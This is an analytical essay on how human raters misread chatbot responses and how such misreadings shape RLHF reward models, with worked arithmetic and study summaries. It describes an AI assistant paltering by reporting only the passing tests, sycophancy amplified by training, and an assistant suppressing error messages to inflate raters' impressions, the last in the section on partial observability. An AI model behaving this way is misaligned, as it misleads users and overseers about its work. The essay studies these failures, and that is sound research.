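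Drawing on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions, Ghafouri and colleagues argue more broadly that developers should ask whether raters' labels express preferences at all before asking how to combine the labels. People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and their answers months later can look almost random. They also form preferences on the spot, so describing the same outcome as a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate leads to different choices. Raters also understand the criteria differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. A rater who always reads the instructions in an unintended way will give consistent answers, so repeating the questions would not expose the problem.

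For the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. Leaving out the raters who were highly inconsistent by this measure flipped the majority's verdict of harmful or not harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average.

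Raters in PluriHarms judged what users asked, not what models answered, so the 18.6% is not a rate of misreading. It is not a rate of careless rating either, because careful raters can score as inconsistent. A rater who notices that one privacy question is harmless and another dangerous will give them very different scores, and will look less consistent than someone who reacts to the theme alone. Some prompts are also borderline, so their verdicts would flip after almost any change in the group of raters. In a simulation with panels of five, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent raters voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent ones did.

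Other results in the paper are closer to evidence of misreading. Two of the prompts asked, in different words, how to run a nuclear reactor dangerously while defeating its safety systems. Twenty-four percent of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, and one gave the first 100 and the second 0. Only 5% of raters had such a gap between two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

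Ghafouri and colleagues infer that people formed their judgements on the spot from whatever wording stood out. But the second reactor prompt opens with a request to "maximize reactor power output" and mentions suppressing the automatic shutdown only at the end, so a hurried rater could take it for an ordinary engineering question. Another rater might read to the end without knowing what boron does in a reactor. The scores would be the same in each case, and researchers could tell the cases apart only by asking raters what they thought the prompt was requesting.

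The researchers consider whether inattention could explain the inconsistencies. They reply that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that they depend on wording and content, which random carelessness would not explain. This is a fair response to the claim that raters weren't trying, but it does little to rule out misunderstanding, because attention checks don't test whether someone understood a difficult sentence, and misreading should also depend on wording.

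They also classified 44 cases from another dataset, PRISM, in which the same person had scored identical responses at least 15 points apart. They attributed only four (9%) to careless reading or confusion about the task. In 25 cases they concluded that the rater had no real preference, and in 14 that the rater had formed one on the spot.

The 9% is probably too low. In one case, a user asked for a short story about chicken and dumplings, and the model gave advice on planning a cookbook. A rater scored this response 100 once and 50 another time. The researchers suggest that it could count either as anticipating what the user needed or as ignoring the request, but a rater who had forgotten or skimmed the request could also have given the 100. In another case, a model accurately explained whether a geocache can be buried, and a rater scored the explanation 89 and then 15. The researchers treat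 this as a case where the rater had no real preference, but misreading the answer once would explain the scores just as well. They acknowledge that their categories are interpretations, because they could not observe what the raters were thinking.

Comparing human labels with models' judgements can at least show where mistakes may lie. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) examined a reward model before and after training on Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 pairs. The reward model contradicted the human label both times on 18% of the pairs. When GPT-4-Turbo judged which response was more helpful or harmless, it agreed with the human label on only 34% of those pairs, compared with 86% of the pairs where the reward model had matched the label both times.

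Some of the disputed labels are probably errors, and some of those errors may come from misreading. But two models can share a bias toward the same kind of response, so the human may have noticed something that both missed. The disputed pairs would be good ones to start with when asking raters what they understood.

### Testing comprehension alongside the rating

None of these studies combined ratings of a model's responses with a test of what the raters had understood. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), which has a similar sequence of tasks, seven raters chose between the responses in 23 pairs and then answered two or three questions about attributes of each pair. But these questions collected further judgements and did not test the raters' understanding. The researchers had also picked 21 of the pairs because models disagreed about which response was better, so the results would not show how often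 misreading leads to a wrong judgement in ordinary rating work.

QuALITY is a model for a better test. It gave some readers 45 seconds with a story and others as long as they liked. On the questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong, the unhurried readers were right 89% of the time. Even with the full text and no deadline, people missed about one in nine of these questions, although not all of their errors were misreadings. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debaters considered the official answer debatable or wrong for about 13% of the questions they argued over.

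A rating study could use this method. Raters would choose between two responses under their usual time limit. For a random sample of pairs, they would then answer a question about the passage most important to the comparison. In the lease example, they would be asked whether the response says a tenant who finds a replacement can leave without notice. Readers with no time limit would answer the same questions to provide the gold labels. If these readers disagreed, as they might over the sentence in the lease example, researchers would record the passage as ambiguous instead of marking one reading wrong.

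Raters who had misunderstood would then take the correction test described earlier, alongside a comparison group that got no correction. Multiplying the share of raters who misunderstood by the share of those who changed their choice because of the correction would give the rate at which misreading changes a judgement. Raters who expect a quiz will read more carefully, so the comprehension questions would have to be occasional and come after the first choice.

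Such a study would not need to be very large. If the true rate is about 3%, the number of independent judgements needed to estimate it to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.01² ≈ 1,100

Khan and colleagues collected almost that many, and the blurred-text experiment collected 3,000. Comparing two wordings or screen layouts with the same precision would take about four times as many judgements in total, because each version needs its own sample and the uncertainty in both rates affects the difference between them.

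## Which wording and layout make people take a response for better than it is?

Psychologists have compared wordings for decades, mostly using trivia questions, awkward sentences and advertisements. Their experiments show that people can read every word of a text and still misunderstand it, so getting raters to read the whole response would not prevent every misreading.

### Misunderstanding words that people have read

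When asked how many of each animal Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", often even though they know that it was Noah in the Bible. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) recounts that Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated it in 1981, using four such questions. Participants who knew the relevant facts gave the mistaken answer 52.3% of the time, despite a warning that some questions might be unanswerable. The rate was 26.5% when participants instead judged whether a statement was true and the wrong name came at its start. Replacing Moses with Nixon eliminated the illusion.

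The best-supported explanation for why readers miss a wrong word is that they first compare a sentence roughly with what they know, and look closely only if the two don't fit. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, note that Moses can pass this rough check in a question about Noah's ark because both men are Old Testament figures who received commands from God. A rater could similarly miss that a lawsuit summary says "plaintiff" where it should say "defendant".

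Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether extra help and a financial incentive would let people avoid the illusion. Their multiple-choice questions always included an option for questions that could not be answered. Among 200 people online, the mistaken answer still made up 52% of responses to faulty questions, excluding cases where the participant didn't know the underlying fact. In two further experiments, some students could earn up to €12 for correct answers and lost money for wrong ones. They gave the mistaken answer to an average of 7.8 of 20 faulty questions, compared with 8.9 for students without the incentive. They also skipped more questions and got no more right, so paying raters for accuracy would probably do little to prevent this kind of error.

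Grammar can mislead readers too. Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, used sentences such as "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods." Readers at first think Bill hunted the deer, then reach "ran" and find that it needs a subject. In one experiment, 36 students read each sentence at their own pace and then answered a question about it, such as "Did Bill hunt the deer?" The sentence does not say so, but they answered "yes" 36.1% of the time. When the sentence gave Bill something else to hunt ("While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods"), the figure was 13.5%. Those who answered "yes" to the misleading sentences were nearly as confident as those who answered "no".

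The researchers conclude that readers often settle for a "good enough" interpretation. They revise their reading so that the deer is what ran, but still believe Bill was hunting it. A longer description of the deer ("that was brown and graceful") gave readers more time to commit to the wrong reading, and errors rose from 28.6% to 43.7%.

The comparison may exaggerate the effect of grammar, because people may assume that a hunter near a deer is hunting it, and mentioning a pheasant discourages this assumption. But in later experiments in the same paper, errors also depended on clause order and commas, and a comma should not affect what people assume about hunters. Patson et al. (2009) found the same misreading when people paraphrased such sentences, so the yes-or-no question did not create it.

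In *Cognitive Psychology and Applied Linguistics*, Harris describes experiments in which students often remembered an advertisement's implied claim as something it had said. The students listened to 24 short advertisements for invented products. Half stated their main claim, and the other half only implied it. One version of the advertisement for Eradicold pills said that taking them would get you through the winter without colds. The other told listeners to get through the winter without colds and then, in a separate sentence, to take the pills. Students often could not tell which kind of version they had heard.

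A newer experiment shows why such studies need a control group. In *Clinically studied or clinically proven*, Murphy, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) showed 316 adults a brain supplement advertisement for one minute. Among those whose version said "clinically studied", 49% later chose a phrase with "proven" and only 39% chose one with "studied". But 50% of those whose version used neither word also chose "proven", so the 49% is not good evidence that people misread "studied". Most participants probably did not remember the phrase and guessed what a supplement advertisement would say.

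The experiments on advertising and on Bill's deer also tested people when they could no longer see the text, whereas raters can look back at the response. The Moses illusion experiments are closer to rating in this respect, because people could see the question while they answered it.

### Sentences with two readings

Suppose an author asks a chatbot to check a manuscript, and it responds, "I checked the dates and the quotations in chapter two." A rater may think that it checked the dates in the whole manuscript, but "in chapter two" can equally apply to both the dates and the quotations, in which case it checked nothing outside that chapter.

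Pronouns can have the same effect. A chatbot might describe a program it has written by saying, "The script compares the new file with the backup and deletes it if they match." A rater who wants to keep the backup may take "it" to mean the new file, but it could also mean the backup. In both examples, a careful rater would notice the ambiguity and either check the meaning or mark the response down. Debaters can use such ambiguity deliberately by shifting the definition of a key term.

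Misreadings of this kind may tend to be favourable, because people seem more likely to keep a mistaken interpretation when it makes sense. In the deer experiment, wrong answers fell from 36.1% to 21.2% when the sentence ended with the deer pacing in a zoo, where Bill was unlikely to be hunting it. A rater who expects a competent answer will usually find the helpful reading of an ambiguous sentence more sensible. But this is an inference from sentences written to confuse people. Such sentences may be uncommon in ordinary responses, since Dsouza and Kovatchev found that few responses are ambiguous regardless of the task.

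Taste explains little of raters' preference for the ambiguous response. A rater who prefers it because of what one reading leads them to expect would have no reason to prefer it once they noticed the other reading.

### Hedges

Readers can mistake a hedged claim for a stronger one. A rater who reads "This exercise may help relieve back pain" may conclude that the exercise relieves back pain. Harris gives similar examples from advertising, such as the claim that a toothpaste "fights" cavities, which doesn't mean that it prevents them.

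In *Memory for Implied Versus Directly Stated Advertising Claims* (Harris, Trusty and Bechtold, 1989), people read a story containing slogans in either a strong or a weak form. One weak slogan was that Alka-Seltzer "helps lessen common aches". In a later multiple-choice test, participants often mistook a weak slogan for its strong form, but seldom the reverse. This pattern fits the idea that readers drop hedges. It also fits Murphy and colleagues' finding that people expect advertisements to make strong claims and rely on that expectation when they have forgotten the wording.

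Readers can also overlook a hedge. After reading "In some states, you can withhold rent until the landlord makes the repair," a rater may remember only that tenants can withhold rent, when the answer depends on where the tenant lives. Johar (1995), in *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims*, found that inconspicuous qualifications in advertisements deceived only the less involved consumers. Raters may resemble that group, since they usually have no personal stake in the answer and so have much less reason than a tenant with a broken boiler to look for the words "some states".

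A preference for unhedged answers can also be a matter of taste, since some raters understand "may" but find it evasive. Counting how often people prefer the bolder answer will not distinguish these raters from those who overlooked the hedge. Researchers would also have to ask raters how confidently each response stated its claim.

### Paltering

Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression. Suppose a user asks a coding assistant whether its change works, and it answers, "I ran the tests after the change, and all the log-in tests pass." The payment tests failed, but the assistant does not mention them. Everything in the answer is true, yet the user concludes that the change works.

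The earlier answer about a supplement ("Researchers tested it in a trial of 2,000 adults") is also paltering if the trial found no benefit and the model had access to that result. The word usually implies an intention to mislead, which is hard to establish for a language model, but the rater makes the same mistake with or without that intention. Whether training makes paltering more common is a separate question from whether it misleads readers.

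Harris lists several ways in which advertisers mislead without lying. The table adapts four of them to chatbot responses.

| Wording | Sample sentence | What a reader may conclude | What the sentence says |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comparison with one side missing | "This version of the code runs faster." | It is faster than the user's own code | It is faster than something |
| Two instructions side by side | "Avoid colds this winter. Take vitamin C every day." | Vitamin C prevents colds | Two pieces of advice, with no stated connection |
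| A percentage without a total | "75% of the developers surveyed recommend this library." | Most developers recommend it | Three-quarters of an unknown number do, perhaps three out of four people |
| A leading question | "Isn't a fixed rate safer for a family?" | A fixed rate is safer | Nothing, since it only asks |

These inferences are hard to suppress. Harris reports that written instructions to avoid them did not change students' answers, but practice at spotting them in sample advertisements did.

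When a rater approves a paltering response, part of the problem may be that the rater has no way of knowing that the payment tests failed. The correction test can separate misreading from this lack of information. The researcher would point out that the response covers only the log-in tests, without revealing the other results. A rater who then lowers the score had assumed something the response didn't state. A rater who keeps the score may have understood the response's limits all along and thought it a fair answer.

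### Corrections buried in agreeable answers

People often ask chatbots questions that rest on a false belief. Suppose a student asks for search terms to study the claim that sunspots increase every hundred years. The response calls this a great topic for the exam, lists a dozen search terms, and adds near the end, "You may find that many sources describe a shorter cycle of about 11 years." The student still believes the hundred-year claim afterward, because the correction is so polite and comes so late that it is easy to miss.

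*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how often models respond like this and whether people notice the correction. The researchers put false statements from a multiple-choice exam dataset into requests written in five languages as if by a student or professor. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the requests. A language model then labelled phrases in the answers that challenged or endorsed the false statement, and the researchers checked its labels against those of native speakers.

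Across all models, 65.3% of the responses contained a challenge to the false statement. Usually fewer than half of these said outright that it was wrong. The others used indirect phrases, such as "an oversimplification". Challenge and endorsement appeared together in 29.4% of all responses, and in 60.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most models tended to put the endorsement first. The average response was about 47 lines long, and only two or three of those lines contained any challenge.

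The researchers then recruited 300 English, German and Chinese speakers. Each participant rated the accuracy of five false statements on a five-point scale, read a model's response to each, and rated the statement again. The responses a participant saw were all of one kind:

- an explicit correction with no endorsement
- an indirect correction with no endorsement
- an endorsement followed by an indirect correction
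- an endorsement alone

Among English and German speakers, only explicit corrections reliably lowered belief in the false statements. After indirect corrections with no endorsement, English speakers rated the statements inaccurate 28.7% of the time and German speakers 28.6%. After explicit corrections, the figures were 46.7% and 43.8%, so even explicit corrections often failed to convince people.

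Among the Chinese speakers, by contrast, only endorsement followed by indirect correction produced a significant change. This difference may reflect their higher average education or different conventions for disagreeing politely. It may also be due to chance, because dividing 300 people among three languages and four kinds of response leaves only about 25 in each group.

These results do not show how many people misread the responses, because participants were not asked what the response said. Someone may have understood that the response gave 11 years but trusted their own memory over the chatbot. The material was also technical, and participants had a reason to skim because they had to pick out three search terms they would use. The false statements were the same in all four groups, so the comparison between explicit and indirect corrections is more informative than either figure alone.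 But the study used responses that models had produced instead of editing one response into four versions, so the groups may have differed in more than the directness of the correction.

A rater who misses a gently worded correction may also rate the response too high or too low. One who shares the false belief may like the response because it seems to agree, while one who knows the facts may mark it down because it seems to leave the error uncorrected. If a rater notices and understands the correction and likes the response for being polite, that is a matter of taste rather than a misreading.

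### Confident and complex language

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a response's tone affects how many errors people find in it. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They sometimes added an instruction, hidden from raters, to be cautious and uncertain, to be authoritative and persuasive, to use short words as if talking to a child, or to use technical terms like an expert. They collected 1,500 responses, including some written without an added instruction.

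Separate groups of paid raters scored the overall quality of the responses, marked their errors, and judged how assertive and complex they were. These last judgements confirmed that the instructions had changed the writing as intended. The three researchers also checked 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows how often raters and researchers found a factual error, or a statement that misrepresented something in the user's request. It leaves out refusals, because the cautious instruction raised them from 3.5% to 24%.

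| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: researchers | Request misrepresented: raters | Request misrepresented: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

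Raters reported fewer errors than the researchers did in every type of response, but tone made a large difference. In cautious responses, raters reported more than half as many errors of each kind as the researchers did. In authoritative responses, they reported only about a tenth as many. Complexity mattered much less. Raters reported between a fifth and a quarter as many errors as the researchers whether the language was simple or complex.

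The researchers' own figures are less certain, because they knew what they were testing and their subset of 300 included at most about 60 responses per instruction. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% therefore comes from only a handful of responses. The raters' figures are based on many more responses, and they fall by about two-thirds between the cautious and the authoritative responses. That drop could reflect the true error rate only if authoritative responses contained far fewer errors than cautious ones, and the researchers found no sign of that.

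A rater who accepts a false statement about sloe gin has probably understood it and believed it. The instructions told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 per pair of responses and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. Most of the missed factual errors therefore look like a lack of knowledge or checking rather than misreading.

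Raters could tell whether a response misrepresented the request by reading alone, because both texts were on the screen. For example, they could check a summary against the article it summarised. They reported misrepresentation in 8.5% of cautious responses and 2.6% of authoritative ones, so a confident tone seems to make people compare the two texts less carefully. This is the study's best evidence of misreading, although it does not show whether raters skipped the relevant passage or read it and missed the difference.

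The study also suggests that a rater's general impression of a response can affect judgements of specific errors. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed a response that the model had written for a different request. Raters noticed the mismatch and scored these responses lower over 97% of the time. Raters also marked these responses as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, though neither depends on the request. The researchers suspect that raters decide a response is bad and then see faults in it. The same process could lead raters to overlook faults in a response that makes a good first impression.

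Raters also gave higher overall scores to responses that sounded more assertive (correlation 0.68) and to more complex ones (0.53). These correlations don't necessarily mean that raters misread the responses. A person asking how to make sloe gin may reasonably prefer a clear recipe to an apology for not knowing much about gin. Better responses may also sound more assertive. To find out how much of the preference is taste, researchers could show raters the errors they had missed and ask whether they still preferred the assertive response.

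In a preliminary result, Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores, but without the same kind of reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that RLHF raised Llama's assertiveness more than its quality. But the two models also differ in size, developer and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF. Two of the three researchers also worked at Cohere, whose model came out as the more "humble". A convincing test would require training copies of one model with and without RLHF.

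### Length and formatting

In the same study, raters preferred longer responses up to the point where repetition became a problem. This is only a correlation, and longer responses often contain more useful information. Hosking and colleagues also cite a study by Kabir and others, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir's team attributed the preference partly to a wordy, chatty style. That may be right, but a programmer can also choose a faulty answer because the error is hard to see, whatever the style.

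Readers have more chances to misread a longer response, but their mistakes don't necessarily make it seem better. PreferRead's raters skipped more words towards the end of a response, where a long answer may have its worst error or its best advice. A long explanation may also persuade people who have understood it. Hosking and colleagues cite Si and others, who found that people relied too much on explanations that were convincing but wrong. Readers who understand such an explanation and accept its conclusion are mistaken, but they haven't misread it.

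Formatting can mislead by suggesting a structure that the words don't have. Suppose a response about a slow internet connection lists three suggestions:

1. Restart the router.
2. Reset it to factory settings.
3. Call your provider.

A rater may read a list of router fixes as steps to carry out in order, and approve of it because it looks like a complete procedure. If the response introduced the fixes as "things people try", they are alternatives, and a user who works through them in order may erase the router's settings unnecessarily.

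In the clearest experiment on layout, Song and Schwarz changed only the font, printing the Moses question in either an easy or a difficult one. With the difficult font, more people noticed that the question should have named Noah, apparently because they relied less on the first answer that came to mind. But they also gave fewer correct answers to a question that had nothing wrong with it. By the same reasoning, a tidy layout may make raters more likely to miss small errors, but making responses harder to read would not be a good remedy. The experiment used short trivia questions, and a difficult font differs in many ways from a long response without headings or lists.

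Much of the preference for tidy formatting is probably taste, and often sensible, since headings and lists help people find what they need. An experiment could separate taste from misreading by presenting the same statements as a plain paragraph, as a list, and as a longer text padded with repetition. Raters would choose between two versions and then answer comprehension questions, as in the study proposed earlier. If raters answered correctly and still preferred the list or the longer text, their preference would be a matter of taste. If the preference were much stronger among those who answered wrongly, misreading would be a likely cause, though tired raters might both misread more and choose whatever looks tidier. The correction test would show how much of the mistaken raters' preference depended on the mistake.

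## How does a misreading by raters become part of the reward?

A preference label doesn't record what the rater understood, so the effect of misreading on the reward depends on how the errors are distributed. Random errors mostly weaken the reward signal, while errors tied to a particular wording can make the reward favour that wording.

### Random flips and shared misreadings

Suppose a share p of raters would prefer response A, and each label has the same probability e of flipping by accident. The share of labels for A is then

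p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

Flipping a random fraction e of the labels moves the share that favor A closer to one half, but never past it, as long as e is below one half. If 20% of raters prefer A, flipping 10% of the labels raises its share to 26%, and flipping 40% raises it to 44%. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to a flip rate of 5% because half of the random answers are right anyway.

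A developer who knows e can correct for the flipped labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a way to do this for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The correction subtracts the expected effect of the flipped labels and divides by 1 − 2e. The same operation on the share of labels turns 26% back into 20%. The correction fails when e is one half, because the labels are then random.

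Misreading follows different arithmetic. Take a response with a flaw that its ambiguous wording makes easy to miss. Raters who understand the response prefer it to a sound alternative 20% of the time, and raters who misread it prefer it 70% of the time. If each rater misreads it with probability m, the share of labels in its favour is

0.2(1 − m) + 0.7m = 0.2 + 0.5m

This passes one half at m = 0.6. The table converts several values of m into Bradley-Terry reward gaps, using gap = ln(p / (1 − p)), where a positive gap means the flawed response scores higher. The last column shows how often a majority of three independent raters would choose that response.

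| Probability of misreading (m) | Labels for the flawed response | Reward gap | Majority of three chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | −1.39 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 40% | −0.41 | 35% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 55% | +0.20 | 57% |
| 1 | 70% | +0.85 | 78% |

Extra raters help at m = 0.4, where a majority vote lowers the flawed response's share from 40% to 35%. At m = 0.7, a majority vote raises that share from 55% to 57%, and a panel of 101 raters would choose the flawed response about 84% of the time. Correcting for random flips also increases the error at m = 0.7, where a developer who assumed a 10% flip rate would adjust the 55% to 56%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that existing corrections mostly assume uniform error rates, whereas errors in preference data tend to depend on the item.

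The debate experiments suggested that perhaps 5% to 12% of all judgements rested on a misreading, and at m = 0.1 the flawed response would get only 25% of the labels, well short of the tie at m = 0.6. But those misreading rates are averages over many sentences, and some wordings mislead far more people. Over half of the participants' answers to the Moses questions were mistaken, even though they knew the facts. The threshold also depends on the flaw. If raters who noticed it still preferred the response 40% of the time, a misreading probability of one third would produce a tie. Reversals are therefore most likely where most people misread the wording, or where the flaw only slightly outweighs the response's merits. Misreading cannot reverse the result if even the raters who misread the response prefer it less than half the time.

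A shared error can also distort the reward without reversing any preference. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply similar arithmetic to another shared influence, the possible effect of distressing working conditions on raters' preferences. In one illustration, a fifth of the labels shift by 15 percentage points, which moves an even split to 53% and creates a reward gap of 0.12. They also calculate that 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200 under similar conditions may provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. This makes the preference rate harder to estimate but doesn't change the average shift. Recruiting more varied raters would therefore make the estimate more precise, but it would not remove a misreading that they all tend to make.

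### How training spreads the wording

Suppose a chatbot answers the lease question many times during training, and one answer in ten happens to use a flawed, ambiguous sentence. The reward model scores these answers slightly higher than the others. Each update makes the higher-scoring answers a little more probable, so the next batch contains more ambiguous answers, which again score higher than the rest. As long as its wording varies during training, the chatbot can learn to use the ambiguous sentence without knowing how people read or aiming to mislead them. The robot that held its gripper in front of the camera could have learned this the same way.

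Developers usually penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. If training finds the best possible balance between reward and penalty, each response's new probability is proportional to

old probability × exp(reward / λ)

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The odds of the ambiguous wording against the clear one therefore change by a factor of exp(gap / λ).

With λ = 0.1, an illustrative value, the gap of +0.20 multiplies the odds of the ambiguous wording by about 7.4. If the chatbot has only these two wordings to choose from, the ambiguous one rises from 10% of answers to 45%. Using the majority of three raters as the label would widen the gap to 0.30 and raise the share to 69%. Near the threshold, however, a modest improvement in reading can reverse the effect. If the misreading probability fell from 0.7 to 0.5, the gap would be −0.20 and the ambiguous wording would drop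 to about 1.5% of answers.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general version of this result. The paper studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but its theorems on optimisation apply to any trait of a response. Training makes a trait more common exactly when the starting model's responses with the trait have a higher average value of exp(reward / λ) than its responses without it. Under gentle optimisation, comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough. Under strong optimisation, a few responses with extremely high rewards can outweigh the difference in average reward. A similar condition holds for best-of-N selection, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

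To test the prediction, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N selection increased agreement on those questions as N grew, and reduced it on the others. These results support the account of how optimisation amplifies a reward gap, but they are not evidence of misreading, since raters may understand an agreeable answer and still prefer it.

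Several things limit the process:

- **Starting variation.** Training of this kind reweights what the model already produces. A wording that never appears in its responses cannot earn a reward.
- **The drift penalty.** A larger λ slows the spread. At λ = 1, the gap of +0.20 would raise the ambiguous wording only from 10% to 12%. But the penalty also holds back improvements, because it applies to every change from the starting model.
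- **Other reward terms.** An automatic check that catches the flaw can outweigh the gap. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it, but the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement. A penalty on misleading wording would need a detector that could tell when people were likely to misread a sentence, which seems harder to build.
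- **Raters who catch on.** Readers may become alert to a wording once they see it often. This helps only if the developer collects new labels and updates the reward model.

A few comparisons in which nearly everyone notices the flaw can offset many in which raters slightly prefer the flawed response. Shapira and colleagues show that, when the reward model fits the preferences exactly, the average reward gap depends on the average log-odds across pairs. A pair in which 99% of raters reject the flawed response has log-odds of −4.6, enough to cancel about 23 pairs in which 55% prefer it. A developer could therefore add some pairs that make the flaw obvious. This would work only if the reward model detected the flaw in both kinds of pair. Otherwise, it could learn to penalise the obvious version and still reward the ambiguous one.

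### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In the same paper as the choice-blindness study, Wu also measured how corrupted labels affect reward models. Wu took Anthropic's preference pairs and randomly swapped the labels in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on each version, one based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and one based on Gemma (2 billion), then tested each model on 8,552 other pairs with unaltered labels.

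The strength of the reward signal was measured as the average margin by which a model scored the chosen response above the rejected one. In curves fitted to the results, this margin halved when 16.3% of labels were corrupted for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. The formula for random flips predicts something similar, with the margin halving at a flip rate of about 25% for nearly even pairs and about 19% for pairs on which 90% of raters agree.

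Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% corruption, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. Random flips mainly reduce how much higher the chosen response scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. A developer who checked accuracy alone could easily miss a large loss of signal.

A shared misreading would be even harder to detect, because the test labels would usually contain it too. In the worked example with m = 0.7, a reward model that favoured the flawed responses would agree with 55% of the test labels, while one that favoured the sound responses would agree with 45%. Wu's statistical tests could detect even 10% corruption, but they required several newly trained models or a reference model known to be clean. For misreading, a clean reference would require labels from people whose understanding had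 been checked.

Random errors shrank the scores and also raised the correlation between a response's length and its reward, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them corrupted. With half the labels swapped, which left nothing to learn about quality, the rank correlation with length was 0.39. Random mistakes may therefore make a reward model depend more on superficial features, even when the mistakes have nothing to do with length.

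Which labels were wrong also mattered. In two further tests, Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the smallest reward margins or those with the largest. Swapping labels on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal. For DeBERTa, it reversed 40% of the model's preferences, almost as many as the 44% reversed by swapping half of all labels at random. Swapping labels on the clearest pairs reversed only 23%. This matters for misreading because a misunderstanding can most easily change a rater's choice when the comparison is close.

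To see how the corrupted reward models would affect a chatbot, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model choose the best of up to 64. Wu then scored the chosen responses with the model trained on the original labels. When that model also made the choice, the score was 0.335 higher than for a random choice. When the model trained with half the labels swapped made the choice, the improvement was effectively zero, yet that model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. A developer watching only those scores would have seen apparent progress.

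The zero is unsurprising, since labels swapped half the time contain no information about preference. Using the original reward model as the judge favours that model and treats any errors in its training labels as correct. Wu did not run full reinforcement learning, and none of the swaps depended on wording. The experiment shows how much random error a reward model can tolerate and how poorly accuracy reveals that error, but it does not test the reversal in the worked example. Researchers could test that reversal by swapping labels only where one response contains a particular ambiguous construction, then checking whether the reward model comes to prefer that construction.

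### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of RLHF for raters who cannot see everything a model does. In their setting, the rater sees some observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about the events behind it. The rater then compares outcomes by their expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF ignores the difference between belief and reality, so it learns the apparent value

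apparent value of s = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × V(s′)

Here, s is what happened, o(s) is what the rater saw, B is the probability the rater gives to each possible course of events s′, and V is the true value of s′ to the rater. Training on this reward favours whatever looks best to the rater.

The theory predicts two kinds of failure. The first is deceptive inflation, in which the model looks better to raters than the best model would, and they overestimate it by more than they would overestimate the best model. In the paper's example, an assistant tries to install software and can suppress error messages. If the installation fails and the assistant suppresses the error, the rater sees no message and has to guess whether the assistant hid an error or never tried. A rater who considers hiding unlikely will judge the missing message leniently, and training will favour suppressing errors.

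The second failure is overjustification, in which the model leads the rater to underestimate it less, but does worse work as a result. A successful installation may print no message, so a suspicious rater may assume the assistant skipped it. The assistant can avoid this by printing a long log, even though the rater would rather not read one. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

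They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the same events always produce the same observation, the model that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best model does not look best. The theorem concerns what training favours and does not assume that the model intends to deceive.

Both failures have counterparts in text. An ambiguous sentence would be deceptive inflation if raters thought it promised more than it did. A chatbot that repeats its main point three times because raters tend to skip the end of a response would be overjustifying if the repetition made the answer worse for users. Misreading can therefore harm good responses as well as help bad ones, and a model may learn to pad a clear answer to avoid being misread.

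Developers may get better results if they know what raters believe. In four tests with simulated raters, a version of RLHF that took the raters' beliefs into account found the best behaviour in three, while standard RLHF found it in none. One of the three successes was luck, because the feedback did not contain enough information to identify the right reward. When two outcomes always look the same to a rater, no set of labels can show which one the rater would prefer.

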